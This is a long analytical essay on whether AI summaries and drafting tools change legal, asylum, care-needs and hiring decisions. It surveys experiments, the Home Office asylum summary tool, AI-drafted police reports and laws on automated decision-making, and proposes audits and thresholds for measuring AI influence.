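Judges and officials decide matters such as whether to grant an application or charge a suspect, and they explain their decisions in writing, often based on a file too long to read quickly. AI may have written a lawyer's memo, a police report or an interview summary in that file, or part of the ruling itself. To show that AI changed the result, you need evidence that its text differed from what a person would have written, that the difference influenced a reader, and that the reader then decided differently. Most of the research is about the text, and very little follows a case to its outcome.

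### Whether a summary changes who should win

The experiment by Nielsen and colleagues is unusual because its readers, students from nine American law schools, had to give a verdict. Each student read three complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit by setting out the plaintiff's allegations. The complaints were about race discrimination at work, breach of a company's operating agreement, and debt collection. The students answered factual questions about each complaint, then rated how far they agreed that the plaintiff should win and explained why.

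The researchers randomly gave each student the one-sentence AI summary, the highlighting, both or neither. The highlighting shaded words in blue, with darker shades for words that had influenced the AI's summary more.

Neither the summaries nor the highlighting detectably changed students' views on who should win. The summaries could easily have favored the plaintiff, since one stated as fact the allegation that "Defendant discriminated against Plaintiff on the basis of his race". Accuracy on the factual questions was between 85% and 88% in every group. Highlighting alone cut the average time from about 22 minutes to 16, but the summary alone saved no time.

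This is one of the few direct tests of whether an AI summary affects a legal judgment, but it could have missed a modest effect. Each group had only about 50 students, far too few to detect shifts as small as those in the 2023 co-writing experiment. Changes in opposite directions could also have canceled out.

The conditions were also favorable. Nielsen and colleagues used only summaries that two lawyers had both judged ready to publish, and 58 of 100 met that standard. The students had no time limit and could see the full complaint throughout. A summary might have much more influence on a judge with many files to read and a tight deadline, especially if the summary was bad.

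### Drafting and revising legal work

AI can improve the documents that lawyers produce. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested Vincent AI, a legal research tool, and o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model. According to the Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 law students each completed two tasks without AI, two with Vincent and two with o1-preview, randomly assigned. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* lists the six tasks, which included a memo for a partner, a nondisclosure agreement and a letter arguing about a non-compete clause. Graders scored the work without knowing who had used AI.

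Both tools, o1-preview and Vincent, improved the quality of students' work and raised productivity on five of the six tasks, with statistically significant gains of 50% to 130%. The 2025 working paper version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that o1-preview led to some invented material in students' work, while students with Vincent produced about as much as students without AI.

The trial measured the quality of the students' work, but no judge ruled on their motions and no client acted on their advice. It therefore doesn't show whether, for example, a better letter about a non-compete clause would make the other side more likely to settle. The scores also don't show whether AI changed the students' conclusions, because graders can give equal marks to two memos that recommend opposite courses of action. To find out, researchers would have to record what each memo advised.

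A follow-up trial came closer to testing AI as an editor. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026), Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues had about 100 law students write a memo explaining a legal rule from five sources, some with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and some without. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, all the students then applied the rule to new facts in a second memo, without AI, and had 20 minutes to revise that memo with Gemini.

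Students who had used AI on the first memo wrote better second memos without it. Schwarcz, who worked on both trials, said in Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* that AI had helped the students understand the legal framework. But the final revision made many memos slightly worse, and AI tended to improve weak work and harm strong work.

Everyone used AI for the final revision, so the trial can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of revising in a hurry. Some of the leveling could also come from noise in the grading, since a memo that scored high by luck the first time will tend to score lower the second time. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about running a finished legal opinion through an AI just before signing it. The researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when they are tired or short of time.

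### Care notes about men and women

Officials often read summaries of other people's notes. In England, social workers write a "pen portrait" of each older person who may need care, and a manager may later use the records to judge how much help the person needs and how urgently. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether AI summaries of these portraits depend on the person's gender. The study took 617 portraits from a London council, made a copy of each with the gender swapped, and had four models summarize both versions.

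Summaries by Google's Gemma showed significant differences between men and women, while those by Meta's Llama 3 did not. "Unable" appeared 373 times in Gemma's summaries about men and 276 times in those about women, and "complex" appeared 167 and 105 times. In one case, Gemma described an 84-year-old man who lived alone as having a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". In the version about a woman, it described her as "independent and able to maintain her personal care" despite her limitations.

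Rickman also found that the models had invented diagnoses only 18 times in about 1.6 million opportunities, so the gap came mainly from details that Gemma left out of the women's summaries. Someone who compared each sentence in a summary with the original would often find nothing wrong, because that check doesn't detect omissions.

The study shows that one model's text changed with gender, but not that anyone got less care, because no care manager read the summaries. Rickman argues that their tone and content would probably influence managers, and that meeting the person might not fully correct a first impression. A council could test this by giving different managers the two summaries of the same portrait and asking how many hours of care they would approve. It should test the model it uses, since Llama 3 and Gemma behaved so differently and the versions tested were small models from 2024.

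### Asylum interviews

The Home Office, the British ministry that decides asylum claims, uses AI summaries on a much larger scale. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses an applicant's interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more, into a short document for the caseworker.

A summary like this can harm an applicant even if every statement in it is true. Suppose a woman tells the interviewer that police detained her in 2021. Sixty questions later, she corrects the year to 2022 and explains that she had converted the date wrongly from another calendar. If the summary gives both dates but omits the explanation, she looks unreliable, and a caseworker might refuse her claim partly for that reason.

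The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot of an AI tool that summarises transcripts. Caseworkers with the tool logged 334 cases, and a comparison group without it logged 95. Those with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without it. Specialists rejected 9% of the summaries as inaccurate or incomplete before caseworkers saw them, so the pilot couldn't show what happens when a caseworker gets a bad summary.

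The Home Office did compare decisions, but its comparison could have missed many changed outcomes. Assessors reviewed a sample of decisions from each group and upheld similar proportions. For the most common nationality, outcomes did not differ significantly between the groups. But the two groups decided different people's claims, so the comparison couldn't show whether a particular applicant would have got a different answer without the summary. The numbers were also small. If about half of claims succeed, even comparing all 334 cases with all 95 would give a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

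Caseworkers said in interviews that the summaries hadn't influenced their decisions, though people often fail to notice such influence. In a survey, 23% of users (apparently six of the 26 who answered) were not fully confident in the summaries.

*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, reports that all asylum caseworkers got the AI summary tool in April 2026. The group wants the Home Office to stop using it. Between April and July, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries from an estimated 70,000 cases, or about three in every thousand. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22% of the summaries failed the initial check and 30 of 56 failed at a second stage.

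Open Rights Group contrasts the 22% with the 9% in the pilot, but the two checks may have used different standards. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, quotes the Home Office's criteria for the newer check. A summary fails if it isn't useful for getting to know the case or if it scores badly for factual consistency. The specialists also score its relevance, including whether it left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score can't make it fail. The summary that omitted the woman's explanation about the calendar might therefore pass.

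Whether such an omission matters depends on how carefully the caseworker reads the transcript. According to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page, caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding. But Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, point out that caseworkers don't have to check the summary against the transcript. Illingworth adds that the 23 minutes were cut from the time spent reviewing transcripts, so the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript.

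A more innocent explanation is that someone who already knows the outline of a case can read the same 50 pages faster. The law students with a summary saved no time when they had to find facts in the full document, which gives some support to Illingworth's view, but their summaries were one sentence long. The Home Office could learn more by logging which pages of the transcript caseworkers open and for how long.

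Working conditions may also encourage caseworkers to rely on summaries. Electronic Immigration Network reports that the borders inspector found that management focused on productivity, training was compressed, quality assurance was limited, and 42% of asylum decision makers left in a year. The applicant is the person most likely to notice a fact missing from the summary. According to Illingworth, applicants can correct the record of their interview, but the Home Office doesn't tell them about the AI summary or let them see it.

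There is good evidence that some summaries are defective. The faster reviews suggest that summaries change how caseworkers read, but nobody has shown that they change who gets asylum. The Home Office told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools "do not make decisions on claims" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports*, 2026). That settles who signs off on each decision, but not whether any decisions would have been different without the tools.

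### How a second official could audit the asylum tool

The Home Office could measure the effect of the summaries by withholding them in a randomly chosen share of cases for a few months. Caseworkers would decide those cases without a summary, as most did until April 2026. A second official would then use the full file to decide 1,000 cases in which the first caseworker had a summary and 1,000 in which they didn't.

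In each case, the second official would read the transcript, the applicant's documents and the official policy on the applicant's country. They wouldn't see the summary, the first decision or the reasons for it. The results might look like this:

| First caseworker | Cases | Second official decides differently |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had the AI summary | 1,000 | 200 (20%) |
| Had no summary | 1,000 | 160 (16%) |

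The excess over the 16% noise baseline is 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.4, so the summaries probably changed some decisions. As in the trial with hiring panels, the flip rate is at least as large as the excess. The Home Office should also compare the share of claims that the first caseworkers granted in each group, to see whether summaries make decisions harsher or more lenient overall.

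To look for the cause, the second official would also list the facts that decided the case, and another person would check whether the summary included them. If the two officials disagreed mostly in cases where the summary left out a decisive fact, the omissions would be the likely cause.

Reading 2,000 transcripts at 72 minutes each would take about 2,400 hours, plus time for the other documents. If the pilot's saving of 23 minutes per case holds, the tool saves nearly 27,000 hours over 70,000 cases, so reading the transcripts would use about 9% of the time saved in four months. That saving is uncertain, though. According to an Open Rights Group analysis reported by Electronic Immigration Network, average monthly decisions since April 2026 were 42% lower than a year earlier. The fall may have other causes, but there is no sign in these figures that the tool has sped up the system as a whole.

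The second decision should come before the Home Office sends a refusal, because a person wrongly refused asylum could be returned to danger. If the second official would grant the claim, a senior caseworker should decide it from the full file. This would make some applicants wait longer, so the Home Office should give the audited cases priority.

### Police reports from body-camera audio

Some American police forces use AI to write the first drafts of reports. Axon, which makes body cameras, sells a tool called Draft One that transcribes the camera's audio and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a narrative. The officer fills in marked gaps, corrects the text and signs it.

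From then on, the text is the officer's account. Prosecutors read it when deciding whether to bring charges, and a judge may rely on it when issuing a warrant or setting bail. The officer may reread it months later before testifying. Most American criminal convictions come from guilty pleas, so often nobody questions the officer in court about the wording.

Audio leaves out whatever happened in silence. If a man reached into his jacket without speaking, the officer has to add that from memory. Audio also picks up irrelevant sounds. In Heber City, Utah, an AI wrote in a draft that an officer had turned into a frog, because a Disney film was playing in the background. Any officer would delete that. An officer is much more likely to sign a draft in which a man "refused" an order he may not have heard, and that word could make the difference between a warning and a charge.

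The officer also reads the AI's version before writing their own. In the co-writing experiments, people's opinions moved toward the text an assistant suggested. An officer's memory might shift in the same way, but no published experiment seems to have tested this, or to have compared charges or convictions based on AI-drafted reports with those based on reports officers wrote themselves.

Such comparisons are harder if the original draft isn't saved. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Draft One didn't keep the AI's version. A defense lawyer who found a damaging phrase in a report therefore couldn't tell whether the officer had chosen it or had only failed to remove it.

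California's Senate Bill 524, signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires police reports written fully or partly with AI to carry a notice that names the program. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The police department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage the AI drew on.

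A lawyer who obtains the AI draft can see what the officer changed. But the law doesn't require officers to write down what they remember before they read the draft, so nobody can compare the report with the officer's unaided account. Officers could provide one by dictating a few sentences at the scene.

### Errors in judges' orders

In July 2025, two American federal judges withdrew orders that contained AI errors. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit. His opinion contained invented quotations and described cases incorrectly. Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public education. His order named people who weren't parties to the case and quoted words that weren't in the law.

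The judges explained what had happened in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October. In New Jersey, an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. In Mississippi, a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

AI clearly changed the text of both orders, but it may not have changed who won. Wingate's corrected order still blocked the Mississippi law, which suggests that the errors hadn't affected the result. This isn't strong evidence, because a judge who has publicly ruled one way may be reluctant to reverse himself two days later. The incidents are better evidence that review failed than that AI decided the cases.

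### Language help and legal reasoning

Colombia's Constitutional Court considered a more open use of AI in its ruling T-323 of 2024. A judge in Cartagena had ordered a health insurer to cover an autistic boy's treatment without charging his family fees. The judge had asked ChatGPT legal questions about the case, including whether autistic children were exempt from such fees, and quoted the answers in his ruling.

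The court found that the judge hadn't violated the right to a fair process, because he had reached and justified his decision before he used ChatGPT. It also held that AI can't replace a judge's reasoning, and told the body that runs the judiciary to write guidelines. The case shows AI text in a ruling, but the finding that this text didn't affect the outcome depends on the judge having decided first.

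The Quebec arbitrator similarly said he decided first and used AI afterwards, but his award did not stand. Without the AI's text, the Quebec award had no real legal authority left, whereas the Colombian ruling still had legal grounds that supported the result. A court reviewing an AI-assisted decision could apply the same check by striking out everything the AI contributed and asking whether the remaining reasons justify the result. This would test the reasons, but it can't prove what the judge would have decided without AI.

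Court guidance tends to set limits on AI use by task. Interim guidance for US federal courts, issued in July 2025, warns against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI and tells users to verify its output. The October 2025 guidance for judges in England and Wales lists summarizing text as a potentially useful task, but doesn't recommend AI for legal analysis or for research that the judge can't check.

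These rules are easy to follow, but they treat summarizing as language help, when a summary can remove the fact that should decide the case. Judges can guard against this by also reading the original, as Judge Christopher McNall did in *Evans v HMRC*, a 2025 British tax tribunal case. He used Microsoft's Copilot to summarize the documents, treated the summaries as a first draft, and checked their accuracy. He also disclosed this in his decision, so the parties knew to look for anything the AI had left out.

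## What laws count as influence on a decision

Guidance for courts and several laws on automated decisions sort AI use by task. The laws give people rights, such as notice, an explanation or a human review, when a machine makes an important decision about them or has enough influence on it. California's law requires the most influence and Colorado's the least, with two European laws in between.

### California: replacing the human

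California's privacy regulations cover technology that uses personal information to replace human decision-making or "substantially replace" it. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a business does this when it uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. For a person to count as involved, they must:

- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyze it, along with any other relevant information
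- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

This is close to the review test. A manager who studies the whole file and then follows a biased score has still made the decision, even if she would have chosen someone else without the score.

The regulations take effect on January 1, 2027, and apply mainly to larger businesses, such as those with annual revenue above about $28 million. A covered business must tell people about the technology in advance and must usually let them opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. But Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for tools that employers use only to assess whether applicants can do the job, as long as the tools work and don't unlawfully discriminate.

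### GDPR: decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include decisions to which the person has explicitly consented.

Under 2018 guidance from European data protection authorities, an employer can't avoid Article 22 by having someone click "approve" on every recommendation. Human oversight has to be more than "a token gesture", and the person doing it needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

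The EU's Court of Justice went further in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman's creditworthiness, and a bank had then refused her a loan. When she asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA declined to reveal the details and argued that the bank had made the decision.

The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. Otherwise, the woman would have had little protection. SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score because it hadn't refused the loan, and the bank couldn't have explained the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority over the loan, but SCHUFA had much of the real authority.

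The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. *SCHUFA* therefore clearly covers a reader who nearly always follows the machine, but it doesn't settle the minimum reliance required. It also doesn't require proof that the bank would have granted the loan without the score.

Under Britain's version of the GDPR, as amended in 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. An asylum caseworker who reads the whole interview transcript would clearly be involved. One who relies on an AI summary might be too, because the summary describes the claim and the caseworker still has to choose the outcome.

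### The EU AI Act: "materially influencing the outcome"

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by their intended use. It lists "high-risk" uses, including evaluating job candidates, assessing students' learning, examining asylum claims, and helping judges research and apply the law. Companies that sell or use such systems have duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight.

Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The Act's preamble explains that such a system has no impact on the "substance, and thereby the outcome" of the decision. The exemption is for systems intended to do one of four things:

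- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories
- improve the result of work that a human has already completed
- detect departures from past decisions, such as a teacher's usual grading, without replacing the human assessment
- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing files or translating documents.

The preamble's example of improving completed work is a tool that improves the language of an already drafted document, such as by making its tone more professional. Our manager asked for almost exactly this. Summaries are harder to classify. A summary looks preparatory when it helps a caseworker find passages in a transcript, but if the caseworker reads it instead of the transcript, it may determine which facts they consider.

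A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work. A company therefore can't avoid the rules by calling a candidate-scoring tool "preparatory".

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed above.

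### Colorado: more than a trivial factor

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, reaches much further into decisions that people make themselves. It covers technology that processes personal data to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone, in areas including hiring, education, lending and public benefits.

The main duties apply when the technology "materially influences" such a decision. This means its output is a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) and affects the outcome. An output can affect the outcome by scoring or recommending, or by "otherwise meaningfully altering" how someone decides. "Incidental, trivial, or clerical uses" don't count.

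The second part resembles the counterfactual test, but under the law an AI can influence a decision without being the main factor. The technology industry group CCIA (2026) complained that this threshold was far lower than California's.

However, the law excludes many writing tools before anyone has to ask about influence. Spell-checking is on a list of excluded technologies, and there are two exclusions for tools that help people handle information:

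- A tool isn't covered if someone uses it "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. The text then adds "of administrative processing", so it's unclear whether the exclusion extends beyond routine paperwork.
- Using covered technology to summarize, organize or present information doesn't count as a consequential decision if it produces no score, recommendation "or other inference" that materially influences the outcome. This exclusion doesn't mention drafting.

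The first exclusion doesn't depend on effect, though the second partly does. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (August 2026) explained that output from tools used only to summarize or draft can't count as material influence, because the law doesn't cover the tools themselves.

The law also gives people who receive an unfavorable decision a right to ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, and must consider the available relevant primary evidence. They must also understand the main factors behind the AI's output and not "default to the system output". But the employer only has to offer this review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

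### Colorado's presumption of influence

A rejected candidate usually cannot prove that a score influenced a private discussion. Colorado's attorney general addressed this problem in rules adopted on November 19, 2026. Under the main provision, quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), the state will presume material influence if the AI produces "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision.

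The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about how the person actually decided. According to Staney, relevant evidence includes:

- an independent review of "substantial information" other than the AI's output
- enough time to carry out that review
- the authority to review the case independently
- expertise in the subject
- a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

The rules illustrate this with a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because she saw the scores, but she can probably rebut it with evidence of her own review. She couldn't rebut it if she had hired the top candidate on the AI's list without looking at anything else.

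The wording changed during the rulemaking. In August, the Colorado Department of Law proposed two standards. Under the first, an output was too minor to count only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under the second, it could be too minor if other evidence played a "significantly larger role". Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, thought the second would be easier for businesses to meet. The department chose the second standard for its October draft, and Crenshaw (2026) welcomed that choice in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission from the US Chamber of Commerce.

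The first standard usefully counted it as evidence against influence if the decision maker had recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output. The tests for opinion shift and weight of advice also start from such a record. It isn't on Staney's list from the adopted rules, but an employer could presumably still use it to support a claim of independent review.

If the presumption stands, a rejected candidate must receive an explanation of the AI's role within 30 days. If they ask for human review, the employer has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 to complete the review. AI "may not assist" with the review. Read literally, this would bar the reviewer from using AI even to polish her notes, a stricter limit than any the law places on the original decision.

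These duties may not be enforceable for some time. Staney reported on December 3 that the rules weren't final and that a court had paused enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by xAI, the company that makes Grok. The company sued in April over the law's predecessor (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Even without the pause, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and businesses get 60 days to fix a violation.

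### Does the presumption go too far?

The October draft applied the presumption only if the output matched the decision. Crenshaw objected that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer and an accurate tool often agree. He argued that the rule would penalize accuracy and reduce the incentive to have humans review decisions.

In the Dane County bail experiment, the judge's decisions usually matched the tool's recommendation even when he hadn't seen it, so a match is poor evidence that a tool influenced a particular decision.

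A presumption only determines who has to produce evidence. The employer knows who read what and for how long, while the candidate may not even know there was a score. An employer that really reviewed the case should be able to prove it easily if it keeps ordinary records.

According to Staney, the adopted version no longer requires the employer's decision to match the AI's output. It presumes influence as soon as the employer reviews the output, though an employer that disagrees with the AI can use this as evidence against influence. Crenshaw had criticized the matching requirement, but he wanted the state to consider the reviewer's authority, understanding and independence from the start, rather than presume influence and make the employer rebut it.

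Colorado's law defines influence by its effect on the outcome, but the rules let employers disprove influence largely by showing that the review was adequate. Evidence that a manager interviewed a candidate and read their work shows that she could have decided independently, but not that the AI's score made no difference. The score might have settled a close call between two good candidates.

Business groups also object to the cost and timing. Crenshaw asked for at least a year to comply after publication of the final rules, and Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports complaints about conflicts with existing laws. The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay together pressed for stronger rules.

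### The interview notes under each law

Suppose all four laws are fully in force, and each in turn covers our manager's employer. In one version of the case, the AI only polishes her notes. In the other, the employer has set it up to add a suggested rating too, and the notes reach the panel with "2 out of 5" at the bottom. The panel rejects the candidate in both versions.

| Law | Polishing only | Polishing plus a suggested rating |
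| --- | --- | --- |
| California's privacy regulations | Probably not covered | Covered if the panel adopts the rating without analyzing it and the other evidence |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Almost certainly not covered | Covered if the panel draws strongly on ratings that nobody has properly checked |
| EU AI Act | Probably exempt, as an improvement to completed human work | High-risk |
| Colorado's law | Probably excluded, as a tool used solely to draft | Presumed to have influenced the decision, and the panel would struggle to rebut this |

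When the AI only polishes the manager's notes, no one person meets all three of California's conditions for human involvement. The panel doesn't know how to interpret the AI's output, because nobody has told it that an AI was involved and it hasn't seen the rough notes. The manager has seen everything but can't vote. Still, a regulator would probably treat the polished notes as the manager's own statement, and the panel's debate and vote as the decision. Otherwise, any business that used AI to polish an important memo could be using automated decision-making technology.

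Article 22 is unlikely to apply even after *SCHUFA*. The panel draws strongly on the polished notes, but they aren't the product of solely automated processing, because a person made the original judgment and approved the edited version.

Under the AI Act, an ordinary writing assistant may not have a high-risk use. If a company sells the assistant specifically for evaluating candidates, it can rely on the exemption for improving completed work. Article 6(3) applies the exemption when a system meets any one of four conditions, and those conditions refer to what the system is *intended* to do. That wording favors the company, although a critic could argue that turning "I'm not sure he's ready" into "he is not yet ready" changes the substance of the evaluation.

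Whether Colorado's law applies depends on what "solely" refers to. If it refers to the manager's purpose, the law doesn't apply, because she used the tool solely to draft. If it refers to what the tool did, the candidate could argue that the AI went beyond drafting when it reached its own verdict. The August proposals defined an "other inference" as "any opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" reached by the AI, which seems to include "not yet ready". However, the phrase "used by an individual solely to" more naturally describes the person's purpose.

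When the assistant suggests a rating, whether California's rules apply depends mostly on how the panel uses it. They apply if the panel rejects everyone rated below 3 without further thought, but not if it analyzes the rating alongside the candidate's résumé and other relevant information.

Under the GDPR, it also matters how often the panel rejects candidates with a low rating. If it nearly always does, the case resembles *SCHUFA*, with the AI in the credit agency's place. The employer's best defense would be that the manager checked each rating against what she saw in the interview before forwarding it, and a quick glance at the number wouldn't be enough.

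The system's classification under the AI Act doesn't depend on whether anyone follows its rating. The system uses personal data to evaluate a candidate, so it is probably profiling him, which would make the exemptions unavailable. An employer that sets up a general-purpose assistant to rate candidates may also take on the provider's duties, because it has given the assistant a new, high-risk purpose.

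Colorado's presumption applies because the panel saw a score. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* observed that the similar August draft would cover most products that score structured interviews. To rebut the presumption, the panel would need to have reviewed substantial information other than the AI's output. But the same assistant polished the notes, and because the employer no longer uses it "solely" to draft, the notes may be part of that output. The panel would then have little more than a résumé as independent evidence.

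If the candidate then asked for human review, the reviewer would have to look beyond the polished notes and the rating and consider the available primary evidence, which should include the manager's rough notes. If the employer hadn't kept the rough notes, the reviewer might have to ask the manager what she remembered, and by then the polished version could have influenced her memory.

### The gap between function and effect

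The rating triggers far more legal protection than the polishing, although the polishing may have affected the result more, because the panel can see the rating and discount it but doesn't know about the edits.

This gap exists because the exemptions depend on a tool's function rather than its effect on the decision. Models asked only to correct or polish a text have reversed the writer's position. The exemptions can also be right. Nielsen and colleagues gave law students accurate one-sentence summaries, which had no detectable effect on who the students thought should win.

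Lawmakers have good reasons to classify tools by function. A software company needs to know whether the law applies before it sells a product, and a small employer can't run a trial with hundreds of files to find out whether its writing assistant changes decisions. If any effect on an outcome were enough for the law to apply, an employer might have to send rejected candidates a notice because a manager had used a tool to correct her spelling, and they would learn very little from it.

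But an exemption can also depend on how a tool affects the decision. California's regulations exempt spellcheckers and spreadsheets only if they don't replace human decision-making. Colorado's second exclusion applies only if the summary contains no inference that materially influences the outcome. A similar condition for drafting tools would close part of the gap, because a tool would lose its exemption if it added a verdict that the writer hadn't reached.

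Even that condition wouldn't cover every harmful edit. When the assistant dropped the manager's wish for a second interview, it left something out without adding an opinion, score or recommendation, and nothing in the laws' lists of outputs clearly describes an omission. Colorado's general definition of influence comes closest, since leaving out an option can "constrain" a decision, but the exclusion for drafting tools would probably keep it from applying.

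The candidate might still have a remedy under a part of the GDPR that doesn't depend on who made the decision. In its 2017 *Nowak* ruling, the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, and the same reasoning should cover an interviewer's notes. A candidate in the EU could therefore ask for copies of both the rough and the polished notes, and seek corrections if the polished ones misstate what the manager thought. This would work only if the employer had kept the rough notes. The candidate would also have to think of asking, because no law on automated decisions would require the employer to tell him that an AI had edited them.

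## Setting a threshold and acting when it is crossed

Probably none of the four laws covers an employer whose AI only polishes interview notes, so the employer has to decide how much influence is too much. A single limit, such as a flip rate of 5%, would be too strict for some decisions and far too loose for others.

### Why no single number fits

The threshold should depend on whether a wrong decision can be corrected and on how many cases are decided. If edits flip 5% of decisions about places on a monthly training course, someone who loses a place can apply again in four weeks. The same rate in asylum decisions might lead the government to send people back to danger, which no later correction could undo. The 4-point excess in the invented asylum audit would mean at least 2,800 changed decisions among 70,000 cases. For an employer that decides 100 files a year, it would mean at least four.

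The limit also has to take account of the noise baseline, which is how often panels disagree when they read the same notes. In the 1,000-file trial, they disagreed on 12% of files, and the edits added 7 points. If the baseline had been only 2%, the same 7 points would have more than quadrupled the disagreement. A fixed limit in percentage points is safer than one that rises with the baseline, because a rising limit would allow more AI influence where panels are inconsistent and so reward an employer for having careless panels.

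An AI model's influence does more harm when many decision makers use the same model. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied the 4 million job applications discussed earlier, all screened by one company's software. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the software advised against 4% for all ten, more than chance would produce. To bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, an applicant would have to apply for 25 positions, compared with 10 if the recommendations were independent.

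Using different models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated 20 firms that each picked an LLM at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms' preferences had been random. Some of that 20% presumably had résumés that any sensible employer would reject.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared model needn't shut anyone out. If every firm works down the same ranking, the runner-up at one firm may be the best candidate left at the next. This argument works well when firms hire the best person available, but it doesn't help a candidate who has to meet a fixed standard if the same assistant turns every interviewer's doubt into "not yet ready".

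### What should trigger action

An employer can act when a tool does a certain kind of work, when a trial shows a certain effect, or when human review falls below a certain quality.

| Trigger | What it misses | What it costs to apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function: the AI gives a score or recommendation | Edits that change the outcome without giving either | Very little, since someone only has to check the tool's settings and prompts |
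| Measured effect: excess disagreement or average shift | Some flips in close cases, and harm done before the trial | About 620 hours of panel time for 415 files |
| Quality of review: time, authority, evidence and errors caught | A careful panel that has only the polished notes | Extra time on every case, plus regular tests with planted errors |

The 620 hours assume that three panels of three people spend ten minutes on each file.

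A trigger based on function takes little effort to apply, and recommendations can strongly affect decisions. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. One explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation takes less of the blame if the decision goes wrong.

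But the same trigger can apply to a score that hardly affects decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants. Among those applicants, the admission rate was 0.42 percentage points higher when officers saw the higher score, a difference that could be due to chance.

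This result is less reassuring than it looks. Only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, and the margin of error allows for an increase of up to 1.1 percentage points, which would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. Officers also saw a score in every case, so the experiment can't show what they would have decided without one.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends measuring the quality of review by recording how long reviewers take, how often they correct the system and how serious the remaining errors are. It also suggests checking whether reviewers defer to the AI more for some groups than for others.

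### A three-level scheme

An employer could use the trigger that is easy to measure to decide where to look, and the one that is harder to measure to decide what to do. The scheme below is an illustration. Its cutoffs are untested and would need adjusting for each kind of decision.

| Level | What puts a tool here | What the employer does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Log | The AI edits or summarizes text that a decider will read | Saves the original, the AI's version, the model version and the writer's provisional verdict, and has raters compare a sample of the texts |
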